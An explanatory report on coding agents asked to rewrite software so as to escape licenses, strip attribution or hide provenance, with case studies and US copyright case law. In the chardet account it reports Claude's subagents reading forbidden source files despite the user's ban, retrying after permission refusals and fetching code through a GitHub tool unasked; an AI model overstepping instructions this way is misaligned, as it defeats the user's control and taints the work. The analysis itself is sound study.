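# Should coding agents refuse tasks that launder provenance or obligations?

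## What does it mean to launder provenance or obligations?

Most published software comes with duties. Anyone who passes the code on may have to keep the author's name on it, for instance, or share their own changes on the same terms. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and works through a software task with little supervision. These agents can now rewrite a small project in under an hour, and some people use them to keep a program without its duties. Critics call this laundering, and the companies that build coding agents have to decide how an agent should respond when someone asks for it.

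### What a coding agent changes

A coding agent works directly inside a project, whereas an ordinary chatbot returns text that a person has to paste in. Anthropic's *Claude Code*, the product page for one of the best-known agents, describes the usual loop, in which the agent searches the folders to learn how the parts connect, edits files across the codebase, runs the tests, reads the errors, and repeats until everything passes. Tests specify what a program does but not how it is written. An agent with a good set of tests can therefore keep revising new code until it behaves like the old code, and the person in charge need not understand either version.

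Rewriting a program with a coding agent now takes little time or human effort. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026), five agents rewrote a face-swapping program of about 5,800 lines under three different prompts. The initial rewrite took a median of 18 minutes. All 15 rewrites passed a fixed set of behavioural checks after the agents repaired their own mistakes, and no person edited the code. Across the study's six projects, the checks ran only 20% to 58% of the original lines, so a pass does not mean that the two programs always behave the same way. Still, the law firm Reed Smith seems right that the cost of rewriting has fallen sharply while the legal principle behind it has not changed. Coding agents are also common. *Agentic Much?* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, 22% to 29%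 of 128,018 projects on GitHub, the main site where developers host code, showed traces of them.

### What copyright covers, and what a license adds

The US Copyright Act, as published by govinfo, defines a computer program as a set of instructions used in a computer to bring about a certain result. Copyright covers how the author wrote those instructions, not the result. The Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression* (2024), a model instruction for juries in the western United States, distinguishes expression, which an author can own, from the ideas, processes, systems and methods of operation behind it, which nobody can own. For example, a programmer who writes a routine to sort a customer list by surname owns the code, but nobody owns sorting by surname, so a second programmer who writes a fresh routine for the same job owes the first one nothing.

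Copying with changes can produce a derivative work, which is a work based on an earlier one, such as a translation, the Act's first example. Distributing a derivative work requires permission from the earlier work's copyright owner. Someone who renames every variable in the sorting routine, or ports it line by line from Python to Rust, has made a derivative work. When a heavier rewrite stops being one is a hard legal question with no numerical answer.

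A license is that permission, usually with conditions. Without one, the owner keeps every right, even over code that anybody can download.

Permissive licenses allow almost any use of code. The most familiar one, published by the Open Source Initiative as *The MIT License*, lets anyone use, change, sell or sublicense the code on one condition, that they keep the copyright notice and permission text with every copy or substantial portion. This is called an attribution notice, the text in or beside the code that names its authors, copyright and license. A person who deletes it violates the license's only condition.

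Copyleft licenses go further. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains that the author first claims copyright, then uses it to let everyone use, modify and redistribute the program and anything derived from it, provided that the terms stay the same. This is meant to stop a middleman from taking free code, altering it and selling the result as a closed product. The GNU General Public License (GPL) is the standard example. A variant, the AGPL, extends the duty to modified versions that run as a public service on a server.

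The Lesser General Public License (LGPL) is a compromise license meant for libraries, bundles of code that other programs call on. A closed program may use an LGPL library, but anyone who distributes a modified version of the library itself must license the whole of it under the LGPL at no charge. In version 2.1, listed in the SPDX license catalogue as *GNU Lesser General Public License v2.1 only*, "modification" includes a straightforward translation into another language, which is a routine job for an agent. Under Section 9, nothing except the license gives anyone permission to modify or distribute the library or its derivative works. Section 2 disclaims any intent to contest rights in work "written entirely by you". The obligations on new code therefore depend on whether it is a derivative work, which the license leaves to copyright law.

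For a long time, few people had reason to test the boundary. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that copyleft always depended on compliance being cheaper than evasion, since rewriting something like the Linux kernel would have taken years of skilled labor. Hatta says agents have already reversed this for small utility libraries and will do the same for larger ones.

### Laundering and lawful reimplementation

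Laundering code means hiding where it came from, or making a duty that still applies look as if it no longer does. Code's provenance is the true history of who wrote it, from what, and with which tools. Its obligations, if any, are the duties that a license, contract, statute or project rule attaches to its use. A developer can hide one without hiding the other. For example, leaving the author's name on an LGPL file but replacing the license text with the MIT license hides an obligation but not the provenance.

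Researchers use "laundering" for the loss of either provenance or obligations. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, mean the loss of obligations. They traced 232,270 chains that run from a dataset through an AI model to an application, and compared the license labels along the way. Where every link had a known license, permissive labels survived to the end 95.1% of the time, while every category of license with real obligations survived less than 7% of the time. They compared only labels, so a dropped label doesn't necessarily mean that a license was violated. They suspect that developers who can't satisfy the upstream terms choose a permissive label or drop the license. Laundering can therefore happen without a plot, as when an agent pastes in a copyleft function without its license header, whether or not anyone asked it to.

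*Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses "laundering" to mean the loss of provenance. An agent launders a repository (a project's full set of files) when it derives a new version that keeps the tested behaviour but removes the resemblance that would reveal its origin. Hu and colleagues hold that the new version remains derived even when nobody can detect it. That is right about the version's history, but it doesn't establish that a legal duty remains. To build their test cases, they had an agent break each project down into descriptions of its behaviour, hid the source, and had the agent rebuild the project from the descriptions. Companies use a similar process to stay within the law.

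In clean-room design, one team studies the original program and writes a specification, and a second team that never saw the original writes the code. Compaq made its computers compatible with IBM's this way in the 1980s, as the law firm Marks & Clerk recounts. The result is a reimplementation, new code that does what an existing program does, and it is lawful as long as it copies the function but not the expression. A lawful reimplementation is not laundering, because laundering removes the trace of a duty that still binds, and here the duty never arose. Hatta applies "copyleft laundering" to functionally equivalent rewrites generally, including ones that are "clean-room by construction", while conceding that the legal question is unresolved. That usage is too broad, because if the new code is not a derivative work, the copyleft author has lost bargaining power, which may well be a real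 loss, but has not lost any right.

The central difficulty is telling the two apart, and the finished code is a poor guide. Moumoula and colleagues compared agent rewrites, made with the original in the workspace, against programs they wrote themselves from a specification for the same tasks. Neither of the two signals of common origin they tried separated the groups better than chance. The wording of the request does not help much more. None of their prompts asked an agent to evade a license or hide a copy. The most drastic one asked for a ground-up rearchitecture, which programmers have many ordinary reasons to want.

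Whether a task launders provenance or obligations usually depends on facts outside the request: who owns the original, whether the owners agreed, how much of it the writer had seen, and whether anyone will distribute the result. For example, the sole author of a GPL library can have an agent reissue it under MIT, but a stranger making the same request can't. People who share most of the facts can still disagree. In March 2026, the maintainer and the original author of the Python library chardet disagreed over an agent-written version that moved from the LGPL to MIT. Willison (2026) found both sides credible in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*.

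An agent has an advantage over any later auditor because it is at work when the rewriting happens and can check whether the original is in its workspace.

### Four kinds of request

The requests that raise this problem differ in where the duty comes from:

- Reimplementing code to escape its license: "Rewrite this LGPL library so that we can ship it under MIT."
- Stripping attribution notices: "Delete the copyright headers from every file in the vendor folder."
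- Rebuilding around a contract, a technical lock or secrecy: "Our trial agreement forbids copying this product, so build me a replacement before the trial ends."
- Hiding that an AI wrote a contribution: "Submit this fix, and make it look as if I typed it."

Escaping a license is the most publicized case. According to TechSpot, Dylan Ayrey, the founder of Truffle Security, and Mike Nolan, a software architect at the UN Development Programme, built a partly satirical service called malus.sh that offers to recreate any open source project for a small fee. It advertises "No attribution. No copyleft. No problems." The satire works because the service offers a version of clean-room design, in which one party writes a specification of the original software and another writes new code from it. No court has yet tested this method with AI agents in both roles.

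Stripping notices is the easiest case to judge because the code stays the same and the license condition still applies. Removing a notice can still be innocent, since an owner may be tidying up their own headers, or the code the notice described may already be gone.

Contracts, locks and secrets are harder cases, because the duty involved may have nothing to do with copyright. The 12 Grams of Carbon newsletter piece *Open source maintainers need an answer to AI clean rooms* describes one such case. Someone had posted the leaked source code of Claude Code, feared a lawsuit, and used OpenAI's agent Codex to turn roughly 512,000 lines of TypeScript into Python overnight. The leaked code was never open source, so there was no open license to escape. Rewriting every line might answer a complaint about copying, but it would not change how the source got out.

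Concealing AI authorship breaks a project's rules, where it has any. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found rules on AI contributions in 245 of the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories, about one in eight. With 36 well-known projects and organizations added, the study covered 281 policies, of which 14.9% forbid AI-written code and 48.8% require contributors to disclose AI use. Some projects want an "Assisted-by" line in the message that accompanies each change, while others prohibit the "Co-authored-by" line that some agents add by default. A user who tells an agent to remove that line may therefore be deceiving the project or following its rules, and the agent has to read the project's policy to know which.

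### Answers short of refusal

Refusal is one of several possible responses. Suppose a user asks for the LGPL library to be rewritten for release under MIT. The agent could comply, which is the right answer if the user wrote the whole library. It could comply but warn that the new code may still be a derivative work and that changing the license is a separate decision. Or it could ask, before starting, whether the user holds the copyright. That question is quick to answer and may settle the matter, though the agent usually cannot verify the reply.

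The agent could also suggest a lawful route that the user may not know about. Section 6 of LGPL 2.1 lets a company combine a closed program with the library and distribute the result on terms it chooses. The company must give notice that the library is used, include its license, let customers modify the work for their own use and reverse engineer it to debug those changes, and meet one of several further conditions, such as using a shared copy of the library that customers can replace. If the user's aim was a closed product, the rewrite may be unnecessary. If section 6 doesn't meet the user's needs, the agent can draft an email asking the copyright holders for an exception.

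An agent can decline part of a task by doing only the legitimate work. For example, it can write the new module but keep the existing notices on the files it did not replace. Declining the whole task fits best when nothing legitimate would remain without the concealment, as when a user wants copied files disguised so that a similarity checker will miss them. An agent that declines only part of a task has to say what it left undone. If it skips deleting the headers and then reports the job as finished, it has misled its user about the state of the code.

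## What happened when people used agents to escape license terms?

In five cases from 2026, people used agents to get out of a license or a contract. The maintainer of the Python library chardet published the transcripts of his sessions with the agent, so anyone can follow that rewrite file by file. The evidence for the other four cases comes from announcements, news reports or one side's complaint.

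### Why chardet's maintainer wanted a rewrite

chardet guesses which character encoding a piece of text uses, so that a program can read an old Japanese web page, for example, without turning it into gibberish. Mark Pilgrim wrote it in 2006 by porting C++ code from Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, and released it under the LGPL. Dan Blanchard took over as maintainer in 2012 and has made hundreds of changes since. The library has over 130 million downloads a month.

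Chardet's LGPL license bothered Blanchard for a decade. In 2015 Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, asked him about adding chardet to the standard library, the modules that ship with the language, but the LGPL ruled it out. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes a 2021 comment in which Blanchard said he would change the license if he could. He owned his additions, but not the code by Pilgrim and others that they were built on.

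The library was also slow. Blanchard's version 6.0.0 raised accuracy on his test files from 65% to 88% but cut speed from 55 files a second to 11, because each new language added detectors that ran on every byte. Speed was therefore a second purpose of the rewrite, and an agent would have done much the same work for a user who cared only about speed.

Blanchard's first list of requirements said the new version had to keep chardet's name and public interface, run fast, and contain nothing based on GPL or LGPL code. He told Claude, Anthropic's model, to start from an empty repository and not to look at the existing chardet code. The rewrite took five days with Claude, and he estimates that doing it by hand would have taken him months at best. He also used Claude because he had known the old design for over ten years and expected people to distrust any replacement he typed himself.

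He calls the process an approximation of a clean room. The person who wrote the specification knew the old code well, and the model that wrote the new code had been trained on the old code.

### What the transcripts show

Claude searched for the old code on the first day, 25 February. A subagent, a helper that Claude starts for a narrower job, tried to list every file in Blanchard's local copy of chardet. Blanchard refused permission and interrupted the run, then refused again when the subagent tried a different command. Claude stopped searching this way only after he moved the empty repository to a folder well away from the old copy.

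Later that day Blanchard himself directed Claude to three old files. One sorted encodings by era, and he wanted the new version to sort them the same way. The other two helped prepare training data for the language models. He told Claude that it could take inspiration from one of those two, and that it could use the facts in the other but not copy its code. By his count, he had made every commit to two of the three files and 14 of the 17 commits to the third, where the other three commits fixed typos and annotations. If that is right, he was free to reuse the material under any license he liked.

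On 26 February he asked for a speed comparison with earlier releases, and Claude read two versions of the old package's top-level file to see which parameters its functions took.

The largest exposure came on 27 February, when Blanchard wanted version 7 to accept the same optional settings as version 6. Without Blanchard asking for it, Claude's subagents decided to check how those settings had worked and read the whole of a central file, universaldetector.py, through a tool connected to GitHub. One subagent was working from the prompt "Research chardet 6.x compat params", which, as Blanchard quotes it, contains no reminder of the ban. Git, which records a project's history, attributes 510 of the file's 567 lines to Blanchard and 32 to Pilgrim. This line count is a weak defence, though, because Blanchard concedes that the file still contains design patterns from Mozilla.

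The timing helps him more, because the new detection engine had been in the repository for two days by then. He says the subagents took only a threshold value, a table of encoding names and some defaults from the file. The old version's detection files never entered the model's context.

Blanchard writes in his summary that subagents read old source code in three sessions despite his instructions. But his log lists reads under five session numbers, and in three of those he had told Claude to look. The reads he ordered are probably the easiest to defend, since an author can reuse his own work, but they also mean that Blanchard made exceptions to his own ban from the first day. An agent in that position has to take the user's word about who wrote which file unless it checks the commit history, which takes one command for a public project.

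### The release and Mark Pilgrim's objection

Willison dates the release of chardet 7.0.0 to 3 March. The release notes described it as a ground-up rewrite under the MIT license and a drop-in replacement for versions 5 and 6. A reader commenting under Corbet's article cited a speed gain of 30 times from the release notes, but Blanchard's later account gives 41 times in one place and "almost 50x", measured against version 6, in another.

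Pilgrim objected the next day in a GitHub issue titled "No right to relicense this project". He wrote that the LGPL requires modified versions to stay under the LGPL, and that the maintainers' claim of a complete rewrite made no difference because they had had ample exposure to the original. He added that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights.

In his reply, Blanchard agreed that he had not had the separation that a clean room requires. He argued that a clean room is only a way to ensure that new code is not derivative, and that he could show this by measuring the result. He had run JPlag, a plagiarism checker that ignores variable names and formatting, though how much its scores can prove is a separate question. Willison quotes a maximum similarity of 1.29% with the previous release. Blanchard's fuller account gives a maximum of 1.30% and an average of 0.04%, and most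 of the apparent disagreement between accounts comes from quoting different columns of the same table. Only three passages matched, 47 tokens in all, and they were import statements, command-line boilerplate and a false alarm.

His stronger evidence is the design. The old program ran dozens of detectors side by side, each keeping a running confidence score, and picked the one with the highest score. The new program passes the text through 12 stages in sequence, and each stage either gives an answer or shortens the list of candidates. The new program has about 4,000 lines of Python, against about 10,600 in version 6, not counting generated language data.

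Blanchard also wrote in the reply that he had started "in an empty repository with no access to the old source tree". That is roughly true of the start, once he had blocked the subagent, but not of the whole five days. Willison noticed within days that Claude had consulted one of the old files, because the plan Blanchard had published with the code mentioned it.

As far as the published record shows, the relicensing has held, but nobody with the power to settle its legality has done so. Blanchard later replaced the MIT license with 0BSD, which has no conditions, not even keeping a notice. That avoids the question of whether anyone owns the copyright in code that an AI wrote. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the GPL and LGPL, said he saw no basis for requiring chardet 7.0.0 to use the LGPL, since nobody had identified protected material that survived in it. He would not have chosen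 MIT himself, he added. Corbet expected the change to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers. When Blanchard published his account, no court had ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite.

Part of the anger was about Blanchard keeping the package's name. Corbet thinks far fewer people would have objected if he had released the same code as a new package. Blanchard agrees, but says a new name would have left most users on the slower version for years. Keeping the name also meant that projects that update automatically received a differently licensed program without asking for it.

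### Malus and the open offer to remove licenses

In *MALUS*, published nine days after the chardet release, Willison (2026) linked to Ayrey and Nolan's service Malus and called it "brutal satire". He admitted that he had needed a moment to confirm it was a joke. A satirical service can still charge users, so his description is compatible with TechSpot's description of Malus as only partly satirical.

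According to the sales text, "proprietary AI robots" rebuild each project independently and deliver "legally distinct code". Advertising is not enough to establish either claim. Whether the work is independent depends on what the second agent has seen, including in training, and a court would have to decide whether the code is legally distinct. Willison's note gives no example of a finished rewrite.

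Malus is unusual in openly offering to help customers avoid license terms. Most people who want to avoid a license ask for a port, a cleanup or a modern architecture. An agent working for a service like Malus would know the customer's aim from the start, but not whether the method achieves it lawfully.

### The overnight port of Claude Code

There is much less doubt about how Claude Code's leaked source was rewritten. 12 Grams of Carbon describes how Codex had the original code and was tasked with converting it.

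A translation is a derivative work, so rewriting a program in another language does little by itself to answer a copyright claim. A Python program that kept only the original's behaviour and discarded its structure would be easier to defend, but someone trying to get ahead of a lawsuit overnight has little time to separate the two. The motive also matters to how an agent should respond, and an agent would have been right to ask why a commercial product with no open license needed to change language overnight.

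### ArtCraft's versions of Adobe programs

In October 2026 the developer Brandon Thomas attracted attention with ArtCraft, a set of free, open source replacements for seven Adobe applications, including Photoshop. TechSpot's *Software is over* attributes the project to his frustration with Adobe's cancellation fees. ArtCraft's users escape the terms of a paid subscription, not those of an open source license.

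Thomas reportedly used Claude Opus 5.5 to write the programs in Rust. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026), a legal commentary on the case, reports that the project describes them as clean-room reimplementations, built from public specifications and from watching how Adobe's software behaves. PhotoCraft, the replacement for Photoshop, relies on Adobe's published description of the PSD file format. Guadamuz cautions that nobody outside the project knows how much of the code Claude wrote, how closely Thomas directed it, or whether the clean-room claim would survive scrutiny.

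Adobe does not publish its source code, which makes the claim more plausible than it would be for an open source project but does not prove it. Anyone who buys a program has the compiled version, which a decompiler can turn into something resembling source. Reconstructing code this way used to take months or years. Guadamuz explains that models have cut the time considerably, since they can read decompiled output, infer what each function is for and rewrite it in another language. He does not suggest that Thomas did this. But if an agent can reconstruct a closed program's code from a user's copy, the vendor's secrecy is no longer good evidence that the agent worked without the source.

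The programs were also less capable than their publicity suggested. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that Thomas promoted them across Reddit, predicting roughly 100% parity with Adobe's within a month, then told Hacker News readers that they were nowhere close to ready. His own roadmap listed them as 45% ready for real work, with an estimated 2,300 to 4,100 more hours of agent time needed to reach full parity. The case is good evidence that one person can start cloning seven commercial programs at once, but it does little to show that agents can already replace them.

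### Asahi Linux's change of license

Asahi Linux makes Linux run on Apple's processors. Apple does not document much of the hardware, so contributors have to work out how it behaves before they can write a driver for it. Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (2026), published in November, thanks one contributor for nearly five years of work on Thunderbolt support, done alongside much other work. Imitating a finished driver takes far less effort than writing the first one, because its code shows how the hardware behaves.

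In 2025, Asahi Linux's *Copyright policy* still favoured permissive licenses such as MIT so that other projects could reuse the drivers. Its sample file header offered a choice between the GPL and MIT. Contributors were also told not to list individual authors in the source files, because such lists are hard to maintain. A file copied from the repository therefore would not name its author.

The November report announced that every repository would move to version 2 or later of the GPL. According to the explanation quoted in Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026), the project had learned of several attempts to take over its work, replace it and sell Linux on Apple hardware. In the worst cases, people had taken unfinished code from developers' personal copies of the repositories and either published it without credit or "lazily rewritten" it with a language model to hide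 its origin. Asahi's developers compared their position to the 1990s, when, in their view, technology companies treated permissively licensed projects as free property.

Outsiders cannot test this accusation. As Prakash (2026) points out in *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL*, Asahi named nobody, so there are no two sets of code to compare and no reply from the other side. As background, he describes two public offshoots that use AI, but he stresses that Asahi mentioned neither. One of them, Gravity Linux, split from Asahi over the use of language models. It openly credits its AI use, sells nothing, and plans to close once its drivers reach the main Linux project. Prakash says it does not fit the description of the bad actors, which seems fair. It also shows that developers can build on the same permissive code with the same tools without hiding anything.

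Asahi's developers were wrong to write that the MIT license "explicitly allows this". As Prakash points out, the license does not allow anyone to drop the notice. If the account is accurate, the people who published Asahi's code without credit were already in breach, and they may well ignore the GPL too. Prakash expects the GPL to help mainly by barring companies from selling closed products based on the code, and by making copies easier to spot, since their source has to be public.

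The new license also makes things harder for people who did nothing wrong. Asahi had chosen the MIT license partly for the BSDs, a family of open source operating systems that prefer permissive terms. OpenBSD's support for Apple machines depends on Asahi's boot software. Some of the criticism of the license change came from the BSD side.

Asahi Linux's move from the MIT license to the GPL had begun but was not complete on 15 November, according to Linuxiac's *Asahi Linux Moves from MIT to GPL Licensing, Expands M3 Support* (2026). Asahi has not explained how it will treat past contributions or whether every contributor agreed. An agent that encounters Asahi code during this period has to read the license for that repository and version, because its knowledge of the project may be out of date.

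### How the cases compare

| Case | Was the original in the agent's workspace? | Was the original public? | Was the result presented truthfully? |
|---|---|---|---|
| chardet 7.0 | Not at first; the agent later read parts of it | Yes, under the LGPL | Mostly; an early statement implied a cleaner process than the logs show |
| Malus | Not established | Yes, by design | The aim is open; the legal promise is untested |
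| Claude Code port | Yes | Only through a leak | The source of the code is known |
| ArtCraft | No, if the clean-room claim holds | The programs are on sale; the source is secret | Readiness overstated at first; clean-room claim unverified |
| Asahi Linux copies | Yes, by Asahi's account | Visible in developers' copies, not yet released | No, by Asahi's account |

The answer in the first column can change during a task. Blanchard began with an empty folder, but two days later a subagent used a network tool to fetch the old code so that it could get a detail right. A check at the start would have missed this exposure, the largest in the rewrite. To work without the original, an agent has to apply the ban to every subagent it starts and every tool it can reach, throughout the task.

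Whether the original code was public matters less than people tend to assume. chardet's old code was public and still carried obligations, and a rival may well be free to imitate what Adobe's secret code does. It matters most in the Claude Code case, where the owner had never given the public permission to use the code at all.

The clearest difference between the chardet case and the conduct Asahi complains about is honesty. Blanchard faced a stricter license, and his legal position is harder to assess, but he announced the rewrite and published the logs that his critics now use against him. The people Asahi describes could have used the released code freely by keeping a notice, but they allegedly took unfinished code and either left out the credit or disguised where the code came from.

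An agent can decline to write a false notice and can leave an accurate record of what it read, though it cannot control what its user later tells others. Coding agents log every file they open by default, and no human clean room keeps such a log for each engineer.

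## When is it lawful to rewrite software you do not own?

American and European courts agree that anyone may write a program that does the same job as somebody else's, as long as they do not copy the parts that copyright protects. Courts have had more trouble deciding which parts those are, and most of the American law on this question comes from disputes over account books, computer chips and video games. People did all the rewriting in these cases, but a judge would start from the same rules when considering an agent's rewrite.

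### From account books to the IBM PC

The principle goes back to Baker v. Selden, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1879. Selden had copyrighted a book that explained a bookkeeping method and included ruled pages to illustrate it. Baker published account books with nearly the same lines and headings, and the holder of Selden's copyright sued and lost. According to Judge Walker (1992) in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.*, the Court held that copyright in a book does not extend to the method it describes, or to anything people must reproduce to use that method. The ruled pages were necessary to use Selden's method.

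Walker reasoned that copyright likewise does not protect the elements of a software program that are necessarily incidental to its function. But he noted that Baker gives little guidance on how to identify them.

Makers of IBM PC clones used the principle commercially. A PC's BIOS is the built-in program that starts the machine and lets other software reach the hardware. Software written for IBM's computers relied on IBM's BIOS, so a rival needed one that behaved identically, but IBM owned the copyright. IBM had printed the source code in a technical manual that anyone could buy. Compaq therefore had to staff its second team with engineers who had never read it, much as a company today would have to find programmers who had never looked at a popular open source library.

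The best-known clean-room rewrite is Compaq's, but it isn't a legal precedent because no court ruled on it. It shows only that Compaq considered the method safe enough to build a business on.

### What the owner has to prove

To win a copyright case in the United States, the owner must prove that they hold a valid copyright and that the defendant copied the work. Sometimes there is direct evidence of copying, such as a confession or a log. More often, Walker writes, the owner relies on access and substantial similarity. Access means that the defendant had the opportunity to see the original. Substantial similarity means that the new work resembles the original's protected expression, so a resemblance in function doesn't count.

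Independent creation defeats a claim of copyright infringement. If two programmers write the same routine without copying, neither has infringed, even if the routines match line for line. A clean room helps prove independent creation by showing that the people who wrote the new code never had access to the old code.

### NEC v. Intel and the clean room built for a trial

In the 1980s the Japanese company NEC sold processors that could replace Intel's 8086 and 8088 chips. Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, the low-level instructions that tell a chip's circuits how to carry out each command. NEC asked a federal court in California to rule that it had not infringed.

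NEC argued that many of Intel's instruction sequences were too short and obvious to be original. Gray (1989), in *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp*, rejected this, reasoning that anyone can chop a poem, a novel or a program into pieces that show little creativity. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that copied a library one trivial function at a time. But Gray added that whether an idea can be expressed in only a few ways matters when a court decides if there was infringement, and that the accused copier has to prove the choices were that limited.

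NEC ran a clean-room experiment to show how much resemblance the hardware would produce in microcode that nobody had copied. The trade publication Tech Monitor reported that an engineer received the hardware, but neither company's microcode, and wrote his own. NEC said the result closely resembled Intel's microcode, while Intel saw significant differences. The clean room served only as a control and played no part in how NEC had designed its chips.

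Gray ruled that copyright protects microcode but that Intel had failed to prove infringement, as Tech Monitor reported. According to the trade blog Smarter MSP, he treated the clean-room code as persuasive evidence. He also held that Intel had forfeited its copyright by letting chips ship without a copyright notice, a penalty that US law has since dropped for new works.

The ruling has limited reach. It came from a single trial judge, and the experiment worked because programmers have little freedom in how they write microcode for a given processor. They have far more freedom in writing a library that guesses text encodings, so two independent versions should differ more, and a close match would be harder to explain without copying.

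### Computer Associates v. Altai, one program in two versions

Computer Associates v. Altai is the most useful case for judging a rewrite because Altai released a version of its program that infringed and then a version that did not.

Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, translated between the scheduler and whichever operating system the mainframe ran, so the scheduler did not have to change. Altai sold a competing scheduler and wanted it to run on a second operating system. In January 1984 it hired Claude Arney, a Computer Associates programmer who had worked on ADAPTER. Arney brought copies of ADAPTER's source code with him, which broke his employment agreements, and used them to write a similar component called OSCAR. About 30% of OSCAR's code came from ADAPTER, and the trial court accepted that nobody else at Altai knew he had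 copied it.

Computer Associates found out in 1988 and sued. James Williams, the Altai manager who had recruited Arney, then organized a rewrite on his lawyers' advice. Williams asked which sections Arney had copied but did not look at ADAPTER himself. He locked Arney's copy away, kept Arney off the project, and gave the work to eight programmers who had not worked on the first version. They worked from a description of the operating system services that the program needed. They finished OSCAR 3.5 in about six months, and Altai gave it free to existing customers.

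Altai had to pay $364,444 for the earlier version, OSCAR 3.4, and did not contest the award on appeal. The clean rewrite, OSCAR 3.5, didn't undo the earlier infringement. But Altai won on the new version, both at trial and in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York.

Williams's project was not a clean room like Compaq's, because his programmers tried to save as much of OSCAR 3.4 as they legitimately could. The basic design of that version came from a man who had copied from ADAPTER. Both the trial court and the appeals court assumed, for the sake of analysis, that Altai had access to ADAPTER when it wrote OSCAR 3.5. Altai still won, because OSCAR 3.5 was not similar to ADAPTER in any way that copyright protects.

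### Abstraction, filtration and comparison

Computer Associates argued that OSCAR 3.5 still copied ADAPTER's structure, even though the copied lines were gone. The Second Circuit agreed that copyright can cover a program's structure, since otherwise a plagiarist could escape by changing the wording. The court set out a three-step test to decide how much of the structure is protected.

In the first step, abstraction, the court describes the original program at several levels, from individual lines of code, through the modules and the data they exchange, to the program's overall purpose.

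In the second step, filtration, the court removes whatever copyright does not protect at each level. This includes ideas and any design choices required for efficiency, because if only one or two designs work well, protecting them would amount to protecting the idea. The court also removes anything required by outside factors, such as the hardware, compatibility with other programs, or common industry practice. For example, the programmer Greenspun notes that a big company's program will use a relational database because the industry expects one, so the court would remove that choice. It also removes material from the public domain.

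In the third step, comparison, the court asks whether the defendant copied any of what is left of the original program and, if so, how important the copied part was to the program as a whole.

Suppose that a programmer called Maya sells a small Python program that works out late fees for bicycle rental shops. Filtration might go like this:

| Part of Maya's program | Does it survive filtration? | Reason |
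|---|---|---|
| Charging more the later a bicycle comes back | No | It is an idea |
| Going through the day's rentals once rather than repeatedly | No | Efficiency dictates it |
| Reading the columns in the order the shop's till exports them | No | Compatibility dictates it |
| A calendar routine from a public-domain collection | No | Maya did not write it |
| Dividing the calculation among nine routines that pass along a running score | Probably | Many other arrangements would work as well |
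| The wording of Maya's own code | Mostly | She chose it, apart from lines that could hardly be written otherwise |

Suppose two competitors replace the program. The first has an agent translate it into Rust one routine at a time, keeping the nine routines and the running score. No line of the Rust version matches a line of the Python, but the competitor has probably copied protected expression. The second gives an agent a description of the fees and the till's file format, and the agent writes a program that looks up each fee in a table. That program copies none of the elements left on the list, even if it prints the same bills.

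Passing the original's tests doesn't count against the second competitor or in favour of the first, because tests mostly measure the function that a court would filter out.

The row about the nine routines is the one lawyers would dispute. The first competitor would say that the running score is a method, which anyone may use. The test can't settle this mechanically. In *Pragmatism in Software Copyright*, Butler (1992) complained that the opinion fails to establish a coherent doctrine, and Walker conceded that the exact limits of protection for structure were not completely clear. The criticism is fair, but the main alternative was worse. In Whelan v. Jaslow (1986), another appeals court had treated a program's overall purpose as its only idea and nearly everything else as expression. On that view, almost any rewrite that kept the original's structure would infringe.

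In Altai the two programs shared almost no code after the rewrite. They shared some parameter lists (the data that modules pass to each other), but most of these were in the public domain or followed from the program's function. The operating system determined which services both programs requested. The overall layouts were similar, but so simple that the judge gave the similarity no weight. Computer Associates had the burden of proof and did not meet it.

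It also argued that companies would stop investing in program design if rivals could copy the results. The court replied that hard work alone does not create a copyright, citing a Supreme Court decision from the previous year about telephone listings. The same reasoning applies when open source authors object that an agent reproduced two decades of work in a week. They may have a good moral complaint, but the effort put into a program does not extend copyright to its function.

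The appeals court sent Computer Associates' trade secret claim back to the trial court, because a rewrite that avoids copyright infringement can still breach other duties.

### When the programmers read the original

The test in Altai applies to the finished program. Two later cases, both about video games, dealt with the copies programmers make while developing a program.

Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a license from Sega. Its engineers bought three Sega cartridges, turned the machine code back into readable source code, and studied the printouts to learn what a game needed to run on the console. They wrote the requirements in a manual and used it to adapt Accolade's own games. According to the engineers, the only Sega code in those games was a header of 20 to 25 bytes, in programs of at least 500,000 bytes.

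Reinhardt (1992), in *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc*, held for the Ninth Circuit that copying a program to study it can infringe even if the finished product copies nothing. But he held that Accolade's copying was fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Taking a program apart is fair use if it is the only way to reach the unprotected ideas and functions inside and the copier has a legitimate reason for wanting them, such as making compatible games.

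The trial judge thought Accolade could have avoided the suit by using a clean room. Reinhardt called this finding clearly erroneous, because programmers in a clean room need a specification, and nobody could write one for the Genesis without first disassembling Sega's code.

The ruling protects copying only where it is necessary for study. Reinhardt pointed out that anyone can see much of what a word processor or a spreadsheet does by watching the screen. Someone who had an agent decompile Photoshop to copy a menu that any user can see would therefore have a weak defence, although the defence might be stronger for an undocumented file format. The decision also left Sega free to argue later that Accolade's finished games infringed. The issue seldom arises for open source code, because the license already lets people copy and study it.

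How the programmers got the code also matters. A month before the Sega decision, another appeals court ruled against Atari, which had reverse engineered the lock-out program in Nintendo's console. Atari had obtained the source code from the US Copyright Office by falsely claiming to need it for a lawsuit. *Comparison of Atari and Sega as to Copyright Infringement by Reverse Engineering* (Tener, 1993) summarizes the result as the illicit copy "taints" reverse engineering that would otherwise have been fair use. The ruling is unfavorable to anyone who starts from leaked source code, as the person who ported Claude Code did.

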